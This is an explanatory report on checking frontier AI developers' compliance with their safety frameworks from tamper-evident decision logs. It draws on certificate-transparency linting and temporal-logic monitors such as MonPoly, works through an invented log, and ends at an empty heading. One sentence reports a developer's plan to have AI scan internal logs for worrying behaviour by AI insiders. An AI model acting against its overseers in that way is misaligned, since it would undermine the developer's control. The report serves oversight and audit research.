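# Which breaches of frontier AI safety frameworks can be checked from log entries alone?

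## What would a log of AI safety decisions contain, and what is a monitor?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from them. These risks are mostly catastrophic: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers published a safety framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

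People outside a developer can rarely tell whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) attributes this to an information gap between the staff who carry out the framework and nearly everyone else, including the board and many employees. A developer could narrow the gap by keeping a safety-decision log, a time-ordered record of its evaluations, risk findings, approvals, deployments and incidents. A program could then check some promises automatically, for example by comparing dates to confirm that a model was approved before its release, but it could not determine from the same entries whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

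The question matters legally in California, where SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone may carry no penalty.

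### From evaluation to release

A framework's central element is an if-then rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe it as a pair of thresholds. Once a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards has to reach the other, and a developer that cannot meet this requirement should pause until it can. This is their benchmark, not a summary of practice. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

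METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests frontier models, lays out the usual steps for a hypothetical developer, starting with evaluation. The developer runs light tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The developer must fully assess the model before putting it on the market.

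The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, which determines the safeguards it needs. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the template's threshold if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters. It also needs identity checks, before release, on customers who want the model's advanced offensive abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient for the risks they are paired with.

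The developer then approves development, release or use only if it deems the risk acceptable. After deployment, it repeats the full assessment of its most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and reassesses the framework itself at least once a year.

Real frameworks don't follow this chain exactly. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the main assessment is now a Risk Report, which the company promises every three to six months rather than at each release. The report covers all the models Anthropic has deployed publicly and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each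 report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. A log for Anthropic would therefore have to record reports as well as models.

### What an append-only log proves

An ordinary database is a poor home for such records, because whoever runs it can rewrite last year's approval and leave no trace. An append-only log makes the rewriting detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function *H* that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a quite different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. For each new entry *e*ₙ the logging software computes

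$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1})$$

so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. If someone alters the fortieth entry, its hash no longer matches the value that went into the forty-first.

The same person could also recompute all the later hashes, and the log would then look internally consistent. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. The hash chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, detects changes to the retained entries and their order, but its check also accepts an empty list or a log that has lost its latest entries. Someone else can detect such tampering by keeping a copy of a recent hash. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has a standard way to do this. According to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), it combines signed summaries of the log with consistency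 mechanisms, which let an outsider confirm that today's log extends yesterday's rather than replacing it.

An auditor can use an outside copy of the log to check that the entries it covers have not changed since the date of the copy, but not that they were true when written or that nothing was left out. Kamimura describes a similar limit in *draft-kamimura-scitt-refusal-events-01*, a proposed format for logging the requests that AI systems refuse. An auditor can examine the logged refusals but gets no cryptographic proof that the system produced nothing unlogged.

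### The entries

Each log entry has a type, a time, a signer and an item it concerns. Eight types are enough to follow a model through the chain above.

| Entry type | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Framework version adopted | Hash of the text, date it takes effect, who approved it |
| Evaluation completed | Checkpoint, test, result, date the testing ended |
| Risk finding | The developer's conclusion about a threshold or about the level of risk |
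| Approval | Who decided, when, and which checkpoint, report or use the decision covers |
| Internal deployment | Checkpoint, date its use inside the company began, purpose |
| External deployment | Checkpoint, date outsiders gained access, form of access |
| Incident discovered | Time of discovery, models involved, first description |
| Report filed | Hash of the report, recipient, filing date, date or period it covers |

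A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's parameters, and its hash identifies it. A product name is not enough, because a developer can keep training a model after the tests and release the later checkpoint under the same name. A log that recorded only names would then make it look as if the tested checkpoint had been released.

The framework's text needs a hash for a similar reason. A fair test applies the version in force when the event took place, but a version number does not always identify one text, so two people could cite the same version and disagree about what it required. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced with reworded ones at the same web address or under the same version label, with no new identifier.

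Evaluations and risk findings are separate entry types because an evaluation records a measurement, such as the share of cyber challenges that a checkpoint solved, while a risk finding records what the developer concluded from it. That conclusion can be wrong even when the log preserves it word for word, with the date and signature.

### Monitors, predicates and verdicts

A monitor is a person or program that reads the log and tests it against rules. Each rule must be written as predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of given entries. A predicate is objective if a program can decide it from the entries, as with "The approval of this checkpoint is dated earlier than its external deployment." Frameworks also contain many subjective predicates, such as "The safeguards are sufficient," which need human judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words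 such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, and that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The monitor returns one of three verdicts on a rule: kept, broken or undetermined.

Suppose a framework requires a model to be approved before it is deployed externally. If the log shows that a checkpoint was approved on 3 March and that a checkpoint with the same hash was deployed externally on 10 March, the verdict is *kept*.

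In its policy, Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will describe the company's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. If the log entry for a report gave 1 March as the coverage date and 10 April as the publication date, the gap would be 40 days, and a program could find the promise *broken* from that one entry.

Suppose that the log holds an external deployment but no approval for that checkpoint. The verdict on the approval rule is *undetermined*, because nobody may have approved the release, or the chief executive may have approved it in a meeting without anyone logging it. If the framework also required staff to log an approval before each release, the missing entry would breach that requirement whether or not anyone had approved the release. Rules about the log itself are easier to test than rules about events outside it.

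A program must return *undetermined* on a bare subjective predicate too, although a human monitor with access to other evidence may get further. This division resembles Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance reviews, which assess whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. The two divisions do not coincide, because if a framework calls for "sufficient" safeguards, nobody can determine compliance without judging sufficiency.

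### What developers publish at present

Searches up to October 2026 found no public log of this kind at any frontier developer, though no source states that none exists. The technique is already used to record software. In June 2024, Apple promised to enter the software of its AI servers in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log", according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that outside researchers can use to check that log's consistency. Other proposals concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions on their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a ledger of hashed and chained entries for what agents do and decide, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logging of their actions.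 These logs would show which software ran or what an agent did, but not a developer's decision to release a model.

Public information about such decisions is mostly prose. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model, describing its capabilities, safety evaluations and risks. Its Risk Reports are more relevant to a log because each must discuss how the company made its decisions, since the last report, to deploy certain models internally. The public versions may contain redactions, though Anthropic commits to disclosing that each one exists. The developer writes both kinds of document for publication, and neither contains the sequence of signed and dated decisions that a program would need.

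Changelogs are closer to a log in form, but they record changes to the rules, not decisions under them. They are also patchy. Zhu examined nineteen revisions, each from one labelled version of a framework to the next. For five of them, all Anthropic's, the developer published a redline, a copy with every change marked. Six came with an itemised list, four with a prose account, typically an announcement, and the remaining four, all xAI's, with nothing. Among the revisions Zhu traced in detail, where the developer gave some account short of a redline, that account failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one, which gives credit for at least naming the type of commitment affected. These percentages deserve some caution because an AI system did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently, but the count of replaced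 files does not depend on that coding.

Even a good changelog is hard to check without the old texts. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed, but they can't confirm it on the portal. If Anthropic had put the hash of each version in an append-only log, anyone with a saved copy could show that it was genuine.

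More evidence is available inside the companies. Homewood and colleagues say an outside reviewer could use sources such as internal reports, system documentation, monitoring systems, codebases and staff interviews. Anthropic has committed to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review will not focus on "substantive outcomes". Anthropic also plans to gather and centralise logs of all critical AI-development activities. It says AI will search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. These logs might well contain the data needed for most of the eight entry types, but the plan is for internal oversight and does not give outsiders a record to test.

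## How much certificate misissuance can a machine detect?

Programs already check logged web certificates against written rules, which makes certificates a natural precedent for a safety-decision log. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a program can usually detect a certificate that breaks rules on format or content, but not one issued without the domain owner's authority.

A certificate is an electronic document that ties a cryptographic key to a domain name such as example.com or, less often, to a numerical internet address. A website presents its certificate when a browser connects, so that the browser can tell the real site from an impostor. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate and is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems each keep a list of authorities they trust. Any authority on the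 list can generally certify any domain, so a single careless one puts every site at risk.

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system in which several organisations now run public logs of certificates. The logs give other people a chance to find a bad certificate, but don't prevent one from being issued.

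### Two meanings of misissuance

Mozilla's *CA/Required or Recommended Practices*, guidance from the maker of Firefox, generally treats any violation of the industry's technical rules as misissuance. Most of these rules come from RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificate format, and the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a consortium of certificate authorities and browser makers.

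*A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani and Hiesgen, 2024) uses "misissuance" to mean issuing a certificate without the consent of the domain name's owner. The holder of such a certificate can impersonate the owner's site even if every field in the certificate is correct.

An unauthorised certificate usually also breaches the Baseline Requirements, which oblige authorities to verify control of each name. But that breach lies in what the authority did before signing, so the certificate may carry no trace of it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* requires an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its check of the name was unreliable, but allows up to five days for most other departures from the rules.

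### What ZLint tests and what it found

The main study of rule-breaking certificates is *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018). They manually turned the clauses of RFC 5280 and the Baseline Requirements into 220 lints, small programs that each test a certificate against one written requirement, and released them as ZLint.

Under one clause of the Baseline Requirements, for example, certificates must be of type X.509 v3, the third version of the standard format. The matching lint reads the certificate's version field and returns an error if the value is not 3. It also includes a description of the rule, the number of the clause it comes from and the date the clause took effect.

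Kumar and colleagues made three choices that matter for any attempt to automate a rulebook:

- They based every error and warning on a specific clause of the two documents and left out other ideas of good practice.
- They followed the wording of the clause in setting severity. Breaking a MUST produces an error and ignoring a SHOULD produces a warning, and only an error makes a certificate misissued. They made one exception, dropping a warning about a discouraged field that nearly every certificate still contains.
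- They gave each lint an effective date and didn't apply it to certificates issued earlier, because new requirements are rarely retroactive.

How long a certificate may last depends on when it was issued. The current maximum is 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026 and 100 days for those issued from 15 March 2027. A 150-day certificate will therefore be compliant if issued in February 2027 but not if issued that April.

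ZLint covered 95% of the certificate-related clauses in the Baseline Requirements and 90% of the clauses in RFC 5280. The 95% figure excludes the Baseline Requirements' rules on how certificate authorities must verify applicants, supervise contractors and respond to complaints. Kumar and colleagues state that a program that examines only the certificate cannot determine whether the authority validated the domain correctly.

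They ran ZLint on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted or had once trusted, collected from the public logs and from scans of the internet. The error rate fell steeply:

| Year | Certificates | With errors | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 12.4% | 26.3% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 8.4% | 29.9% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 2.9% | 26.2% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 0.5% | 25.4% |
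| 2016 | 50 million | 0.04% | 6.7% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 0.02% | 3.3% |

Part of this fall comes from growth in the total number of certificates, which rose more than fortyfold while the number of faulty ones dropped about twelvefold, from 287,454 to 23,207. Three large issuers, Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel, had signed 80% of the certificates valid in July 2017 and made almost no errors. Let's Encrypt had 13 faulty certificates out of 37 million. The 0.02% applies only to the 2017 row. By the paper's count, 140,000 of the 61 million certificates valid that July, including older ones, had errors. That is about 0.23%, although the paper's table prints 0.02% there too.

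Many small authorities did much worse. Nearly half of the issuing organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and eighteen had errors in every one, typically the same error each time. The most common error overall was a website name that appeared in one field of the certificate but not in the field meant to list all its names. This is a mechanical mistake, and by itself it is weak evidence of whether the right person received the certificate.

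### Do format errors predict worse failures?

Lints could indirectly identify authorities that check applicants carelessly if those authorities also format certificates carelessly. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing authorities' error rates with browsers' decisions to distrust them. Among the 16 organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, the correlation was 0.71. Several of the distrusted organisations belonged to Symantec or WoSign, and the correlation fell to 0.58 when the researchers grouped organisations by parent company.

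The researchers call the correlation between faulty certificates and lost browser trust moderate to strong, but it rests on two companies. It disappears once small authorities are included, because so many of them had faulty certificates and kept browsers' trust. PROCERT lost that trust and had errors in all 39 of its certificates, but other tiny issuers also had errors in all of theirs. The researchers don't want browsers to punish authorities on lint results alone. They suggest using the results to decide where to investigate further, and they see a slight risk that authorities will learn to pass the lints and neglect larger problems.

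They also tested some duties that leave no trace in a certificate. A machine can check these, but only by measuring something outside the log. For example, authorities had to run online services that told browsers whether a certificate had been revoked, so the researchers queried 1,419 of these services every hour for about three weeks in September 2017. Just over 9% never answered. Another 25 reported as valid a certificate number that, as far as the researchers could find, no authority had ever issued.

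### When the linter is wrong

According to an erratum, *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* wrongly listed D-Trust, Freistaat Bayern and FNMT-RCM among the organisations with high error rates. A bug in the software that decodes certificates had kept ZLint from reading part of their contents. The original table showed errors in 99.8% of D-Trust's certificates. The paper also wrongly included four more organisations in a longer list because of an error in a lint that checked the length of a text field.

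D-Trust and Microsec, one of those four, reported the mistakes to the researchers, who corrected both the tables and ZLint. So even an objective predicate can give a wrong result if someone codes it badly. Public certificates make such a result easier to challenge, because the accused authority can run the same test on the same file.

New kinds of certificate can contain new mistakes that existing linters miss. *From Public-Key Linting to Operational Post-Quantum X.509 Assurance for ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (2026) examines certificates for two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. An existing linter, JZLint, passed some defective certificates because none of its lints caught the faults, and it stopped with a fatal error on three valid ones.

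### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

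Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the addresses incorrectly. It had revoked nine of them before anyone complained publicly, some within minutes, but three were still valid in September 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service. Exposure was limited because Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

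Fina had submitted the certificates to the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't act until 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. A post about them had appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site, two days earlier. Cloudflare's staff had mishandled two reports sent through its channel for reporting security flaws before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team.

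Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains, but the monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also had too many names and certificates to review by hand, hadn't built adequate filters, and hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains.

A linter might have caught some of the certificates. They also listed test names, two of which, "ssltest5" and "test6", have no ending such as .com or .hr. The Baseline Requirements forbid such names, so a lint could flag any certificate containing one. Most of the other names were unregistered, so Cloudflare concluded that Fina had not properly checked who controlled them. A program could look for unregistered names too, but it would need registration records as well as the certificate.

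These clues came from Fina's sloppy test data. The address 1.1.1.1 is not a clue, because it also appears in Cloudflare's genuine certificate from another authority, DigiCert. If Fina had left out the test data and issued a certificate for 1.1.1.1 alone, a program reading only that entry would have had to return *undetermined* on whether the address's owner had authorised it.

Detecting misissuance here requires information missing from the log, but no judgment. Cloudflare knows which certificates it requested, so a program with that list could flag every certificate in the log that was not on it.

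Domain owners can publish part of the missing information. A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record publicly lists the authorities that an owner allows to issue certificates for a domain. Authorities must check it before issuing a certificate, but an outsider who checks later may see a different list. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) points out that the records carry no date, so an apparent violation may just mean that the owner has since changed the list. A permitted authority can also still be tricked into issuing a certificate to the wrong person.

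For this reason the industry has mostly tried to strengthen the checks that authorities make before issuing a certificate. Since March 2025 authorities have had to verify control of a domain from several places on the internet, because an attacker who diverts traffic can fool a check made from only one, as SecurityWeek reports. Google (2025) describes a plan to retire eleven older verification methods by March 2028 because they rely on weaker signals such as physical mail, phone calls and emails. The Baseline Requirements have also specified since 15 July 2026 what authorities must record about verification in their audit logs. An auditor who reads those logs may be able to test whether an authority properly verified control of a domain, which the certificate alone does not show.

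### Linting before issue

ZLint began as a way to find faults in certificates already in use. Certificate authorities must now run such checks before they sign a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-75* (2024) introduced this requirement, which took effect on 15 March 2025. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted for the ballot, as did Apple, Google and Mozilla, and nobody voted against it. Davidson (2025), writing for DigiCert, reports that a similar requirement for email certificates followed in September 2025.

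Authorities may write their own linters, but the rulebook recommends the widely used ones, which still include ZLint. ZMap's *ZLint*, the project's home page, describes lints drawn from more rulebooks than the original two. The program now also tests the lists of revoked certificates that authorities publish.

While the ballot was being drafted, participants on a CA/Browser Forum mailing list asked whether an authority would comply if it ran a linter and ignored the findings. One proposal would have required authorities to block faulty certificates. The adopted clause requires a linting process but does not explicitly require authorities to block the certificates that fail. An authority that issues a faulty certificate still breaks whichever rule the linter flagged. An outsider cannot confirm from a certificate that it was linted, since a flawless certificate looks the same either way.

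### Why certificates suit machine checks

Certificates have a standard format. A program can find the expiry date or the list of names in the same field whichever authority issued the certificate, so one lint works on hundreds of millions of them.

The certificate authorities also share a rulebook, which browser makers enforce. Its clauses are numbered, have effective dates and consistently distinguish MUST from SHOULD, which is why Kumar and colleagues could translate so many of them into lints. Each AI developer writes its own safety framework, so a lint written for Anthropic's might not work for OpenAI's.

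The biggest advantage is that the public log contains the certificates themselves, which are what the rules govern. A program can test whether a certificate lasts too long by reading its dates, without relying on the authority's description. An entry in a safety-decision log would usually be a developer's statement about an event such as an evaluation or a meeting.

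## How does a written rule become a test on log entries?

A lint checks one certificate at a time, but promises in safety frameworks usually concern several events, such as an approval and a release, so a test has to compare entries and their times. Computer scientists write such tests in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that one event happens before, after or within a certain time of another. The variant used below is metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that formulas can contain time limits, and "first-order" means that they can contain variables, so one formula can cover every checkpoint in the log.

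### From a sentence to a formula

Arfelt, Basin and Debois translated articles of the EU's data protection law into this logic in *Monitoring the GDPR*. Their procedure suits any rule under which one observable action requires another. An invented example of such a rule is "The company must approve a model before outsiders get access to it."

1. Find the event that triggers the rule. Here it is the external deployment, even though the approval should come first. With the approval as trigger, the formula would oblige the company to release every model it approved.
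2. Find the required response, which is an approval of the same model.
3. Name both as predicates, `deploy(c)` and `approve(c)`, where `c` stands for any checkpoint.
4. State how they must relate in time.
5. Run the resulting formula on the log.

The fourth step gives

```
deploy(c) IMPLIES ONCE approve(c)
```

In words, if the company deploys a checkpoint, it must have approved that checkpoint at the same moment or earlier. `ONCE` is one of three operators that cover most rules:

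- `ONCE p` is true if *p* is true now or was true at some earlier time.
- `p SINCE q` is true if *q* was true at some time up to now and *p* has been true at every logged time after that, including now.
- `EVENTUALLY p` is true if *p* is true now or will be at some later time.

A time limit goes in brackets after the operator. `ONCE[0,30d]` covers the past 30 days and `EVENTUALLY[0,30d]` the next 30.

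`SINCE` is useful for permissions that can end. Arfelt and colleagues use it for consent, which a person may give and later revoke. If a company can withdraw its approvals, the rule above needs the same treatment:

```
deploy(c) IMPLIES (NOT withdraw(c) SINCE approve(c))
```

Under the simpler `ONCE` version, the company could withdraw an approval on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and still pass.

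The predicates must also match what the log contains, but ordinary logs rarely have entries called "approve" or "consent". Arfelt and colleagues wrote a table that converts one kind of entry into another. In the records of a foundation that awards grants, for example, they counted "application received" as consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form. At an AI developer, someone who knows the systems would have to decide whether "access opened for customer group 3" is an external deployment. A mistake there would affect every later verdict. With fixed entry types, such as the eight proposed earlier, the employee who makes the entry decides this instead of the auditor.

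### How MonPoly finds counterexamples

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks logs against such formulas. MonPoly needs a formula, a list of the predicates and their arguments, and a log in time order. It can read a stored log or receive entries as they arrive.

The program works by looking for counterexamples. The user turns the rule into its negation, or has MonPoly do so, which for the approval rule gives

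```
deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE approve(c)
```

MonPoly goes through the log and prints each time and value of `c` for which this is true. Each result gives the time of a breach and the checkpoint responsible. If it prints nothing, it has found no breach.

To do this efficiently, MonPoly evaluates the smallest parts of the formula first and stores the results. For the approval rule, it keeps a table of the checkpoints approved so far and looks up each deployed checkpoint there. A rule that gives the company 30 days to do something takes longer to check, because MonPoly must first read the relevant later entries. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues handle rules about future events similarly in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*. Their program waits until the time limit has passed and then searches back through the log.

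Some sensible formulas don't work at first. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. A direct translation has two variables, one for the report and one for the manager. If nobody approves a report, then every conceivable manager is a manager who failed to approve it, and the list of counterexamples is infinite. MonPoly rejects the formula. The user has to rewrite it so that only the report can vary:

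```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6d] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

This reads "someone published report *r*, and no manager *m* approved it within six days." *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) singles out MonPoly as suitable for rules that pair a request with a response, because MonPoly handles past events, future events and time limits. The paper also warns that when MonPoly rejects a formula, the cause can be hard to find.

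A developer accused of a breach might reasonably question whether the monitoring program is correct. In *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider and Traytel (2019) proved that a monitor based on a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm is correct. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used a verified monitor for differential testing, in which several programs process the same input and any difference in their results points to a bug. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel built a monitor that attaches a proof to each result, so a reader can see why it reported a particular case. These methods don't help if someone has translated the rule into a formula wrongly. D-Trust's certificates failed because of faulty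 linting software, and a developer could likewise fail a check because of a faulty formula.

### An invented log

The log below is from an imaginary company. The numbers in the fourth column identify employees, and each percentage is the share of cyber challenges that the checkpoint solved.

| Time | Entry type | Checkpoint | Signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Cyber evaluation completed | A | 204 | 38% |
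| 20 March, 09:00 | External deployment | B | 311 | |
| 20 March, 16:00 | Approval | A | 118 | |
| 14 June | Cyber evaluation completed | C | 204 | 41% |

Assume for now that the log is complete, meaning that the company entered every evaluation, approval and deployment at the time it happened.

**Order.** The approval rule, run as `deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE approve(c)`, returns checkpoint B at 09:00 on 20 March. The company might reply that it meant the approval of A to cover B as well. A looser formula gives it the benefit of the doubt by accepting an approval of any checkpoint `d`:

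```
deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE (EXISTS d. approve(d))
```

It still returns B. The company had approved nothing at 09:00, and the approval came seven hours later, which breaks the rule however A and B are related.

This result depends on the clock times. If the log held only dates, both events would fall on 20 March. MonPoly can still order entries with equal timestamps if they arrive as separate steps in the log. But if the logging software groups them into one step, MonPoly will find no breach of the looser formula, because `ONCE` includes the current step. A sequence number on each entry would prevent this.

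**Presence of a required entry.** Suppose that the framework also requires the log to hold an evaluation and an approval of every released model, at the latest one day after release. For the approval, a breach looks like this:

```
deploy(c) AND NOT (ONCE approve(c))
          AND NOT (EVENTUALLY[0,1d] approve(c))
```

The test for the evaluation is the same, with `evaluate` in place of `approve`. Both tests return B, which has neither entry. If "model" in the framework means a checkpoint with one particular hash, the company has broken the rule.

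Now suppose the framework accepts an evaluation and approval of a "substantially similar" model. Checkpoint A has both entries, and they fall within the time allowed, so compliance depends on whether A and B are similar enough. The verdict is *undetermined*, because the hashes show only whether two checkpoints are identical.

**Deadline.** The framework requires a cyber evaluation at least every three months. If three months means 90 days, the rule becomes

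```
evaluate(c) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(0,90d] EXISTS d. evaluate(d)
```

The evaluation of 10 March is the trigger, and the next evaluation, whichever checkpoint it tests, is the response. The round bracket before the zero excludes the present moment. With a square bracket, each evaluation would count as its own response, and nobody could break the rule.

Ninety days from 10 March is 8 June, so the evaluation of 14 June is six days late. If the rule means three calendar months, the deadline is 10 June and the evaluation is four days late. The company has broken the rule on either reading, but an evaluation on 9 June would have broken it only under the 90-day count. MonPoly's time units run from seconds to days, and three calendar months can last from 89 to 92 days, so the simplest solution is to calculate each due date separately and store it in the entry.

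The June evaluation starts a new period, which ends on 12 September by the 90-day count. On 15 June, the correct verdict on that period is *undetermined*. By default, however, MonPoly treats the last entry as the end of all activity and would report the June evaluation as a second breach, almost three months before the deadline. The user can switch this default off.

### Rules about people and numbers

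A role rule restricts who may do something. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, use a predicate `inrole`, which is true if a person holds a given role at a given time. A program can look this up in a staff database. With the signer `s` as a second argument of `approve`, a company could write

```
approve(c,s) IMPLIES inrole(s,"safety officer")
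```

The invented log shows that employee 118 approved checkpoint A but not what job that employee held on 20 March. Without a dated record of roles, the result is *undetermined*. Today's staff directory can't replace that record, because the employee may have changed jobs since.

Some rules require two people to agree. The formula then has two signers, `s` and `t`, who must differ:

```
deploy(c) IMPLIES EXISTS s,t. (ONCE approve(c,s))
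          AND (ONCE approve(c,t)) AND NOT s = t
```

Only one person approved A, so the company would have broken this rule if it had released A with that approval alone. But the program compares identifiers, so it would count one employee with two accounts as two people. The log must therefore record who made each signature as well as which key was used.

Numerical limits need a value in the entry. Suppose that the company may not release a model that solves more than 50% of the cyber challenges. With the result `x` as a second argument of `evaluate`, a breach is

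```
deploy(c) AND ONCE (EXISTS x. evaluate(c,x) AND x > 50)
```

The company never evaluated checkpoint B, so B has no result above 50% and passes this test. Any other untested model would pass too. The company can close this gap only by combining the limit with a rule that an evaluation must be present.

MonPoly can also add up values over a period. Basin and colleagues demonstrate this with a bank rule that nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 altogether, but his two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so he complies.

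The five kinds of rule need different information from the log:

| Kind of rule | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Order | Entry types, checkpoint hashes, exact times or sequence numbers |
| Deadline | Times of the trigger and the response, time zone, due date if the rule counts in months |
| Presence of a required entry | Entry types, and a hash that links the required entry to the event it concerns |
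| Role | Personal identifier of each signer, role held at the time of signing |
| Numerical limit | Value, unit, name and version of the test, the limit itself |

Every test also needs the version in force.

### What a finite log can refute

However long a log is, it stops somewhere, and the company's conduct continues. This matters more for some rules than for others.

"Never deploy a model before approving it" is a safety property, a technical term for a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. The term has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. If the company breaks the rule, a finite stretch of the log is enough to prove the breach, and no later entry can undo that proof. In the invented log, the proof is complete at 09:00 on 20 March. A log without breaches proves only that the company has kept the rule so far, since the next release could break it.

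"Eventually publish a report on every released model" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens at some point. A log entry can confirm that the company has published the report on a particular model, but no finite log can prove a breach, because a company that has published nothing after ten years may still publish tomorrow.

Arfelt and colleagues could write the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary as a formula, "if the company collects data, it will eventually delete them". They couldn't monitor it, because the program MonPoly rejects any formula that contains `EVENTUALLY` without a time limit. A user can get round this by setting a limit later than the last entry in the log, but that changes the rule. If a framework says the company will publish a report, the program then tests whether the company published it by the end of the log, a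 date that has no basis in the framework.

A real deadline solves the problem. "Publish within 30 days of release" can be refuted, because publishing after the 30 days have passed does not undo the breach. This makes it a safety property, although it looks like a promise about the future. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić write deadlines using only past events. They count it as a breach when someone made a request at least a certain number of days ago and the company has not dealt with it since.

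The same rewriting works for the three-month evaluation. The company is in breach if it completed an evaluation more than 90 days ago and has completed none since. This formula could raise the alarm on 9 June, before the late evaluation arrives. But this type of monitor checks the formula only at times that appear in the log, and the invented log has no entries between 20 March and 14 June. On 14 June the company completes an evaluation, so "none since" is no longer true and the monitor never reports the breach. An automatic daily entry would fix this.

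Formulas about the past are also suited to preventing breaches. Hublet and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which reports violations, from enforcement, which prevents them. If the company had connected its release system to a program that checked the order rule, the program could have blocked the deployment of B at 09:00, since it already had all the information it needed. It could have enforced the evaluation deadline only if it was able to start an evaluation itself.

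### Reducing a rule to its residual

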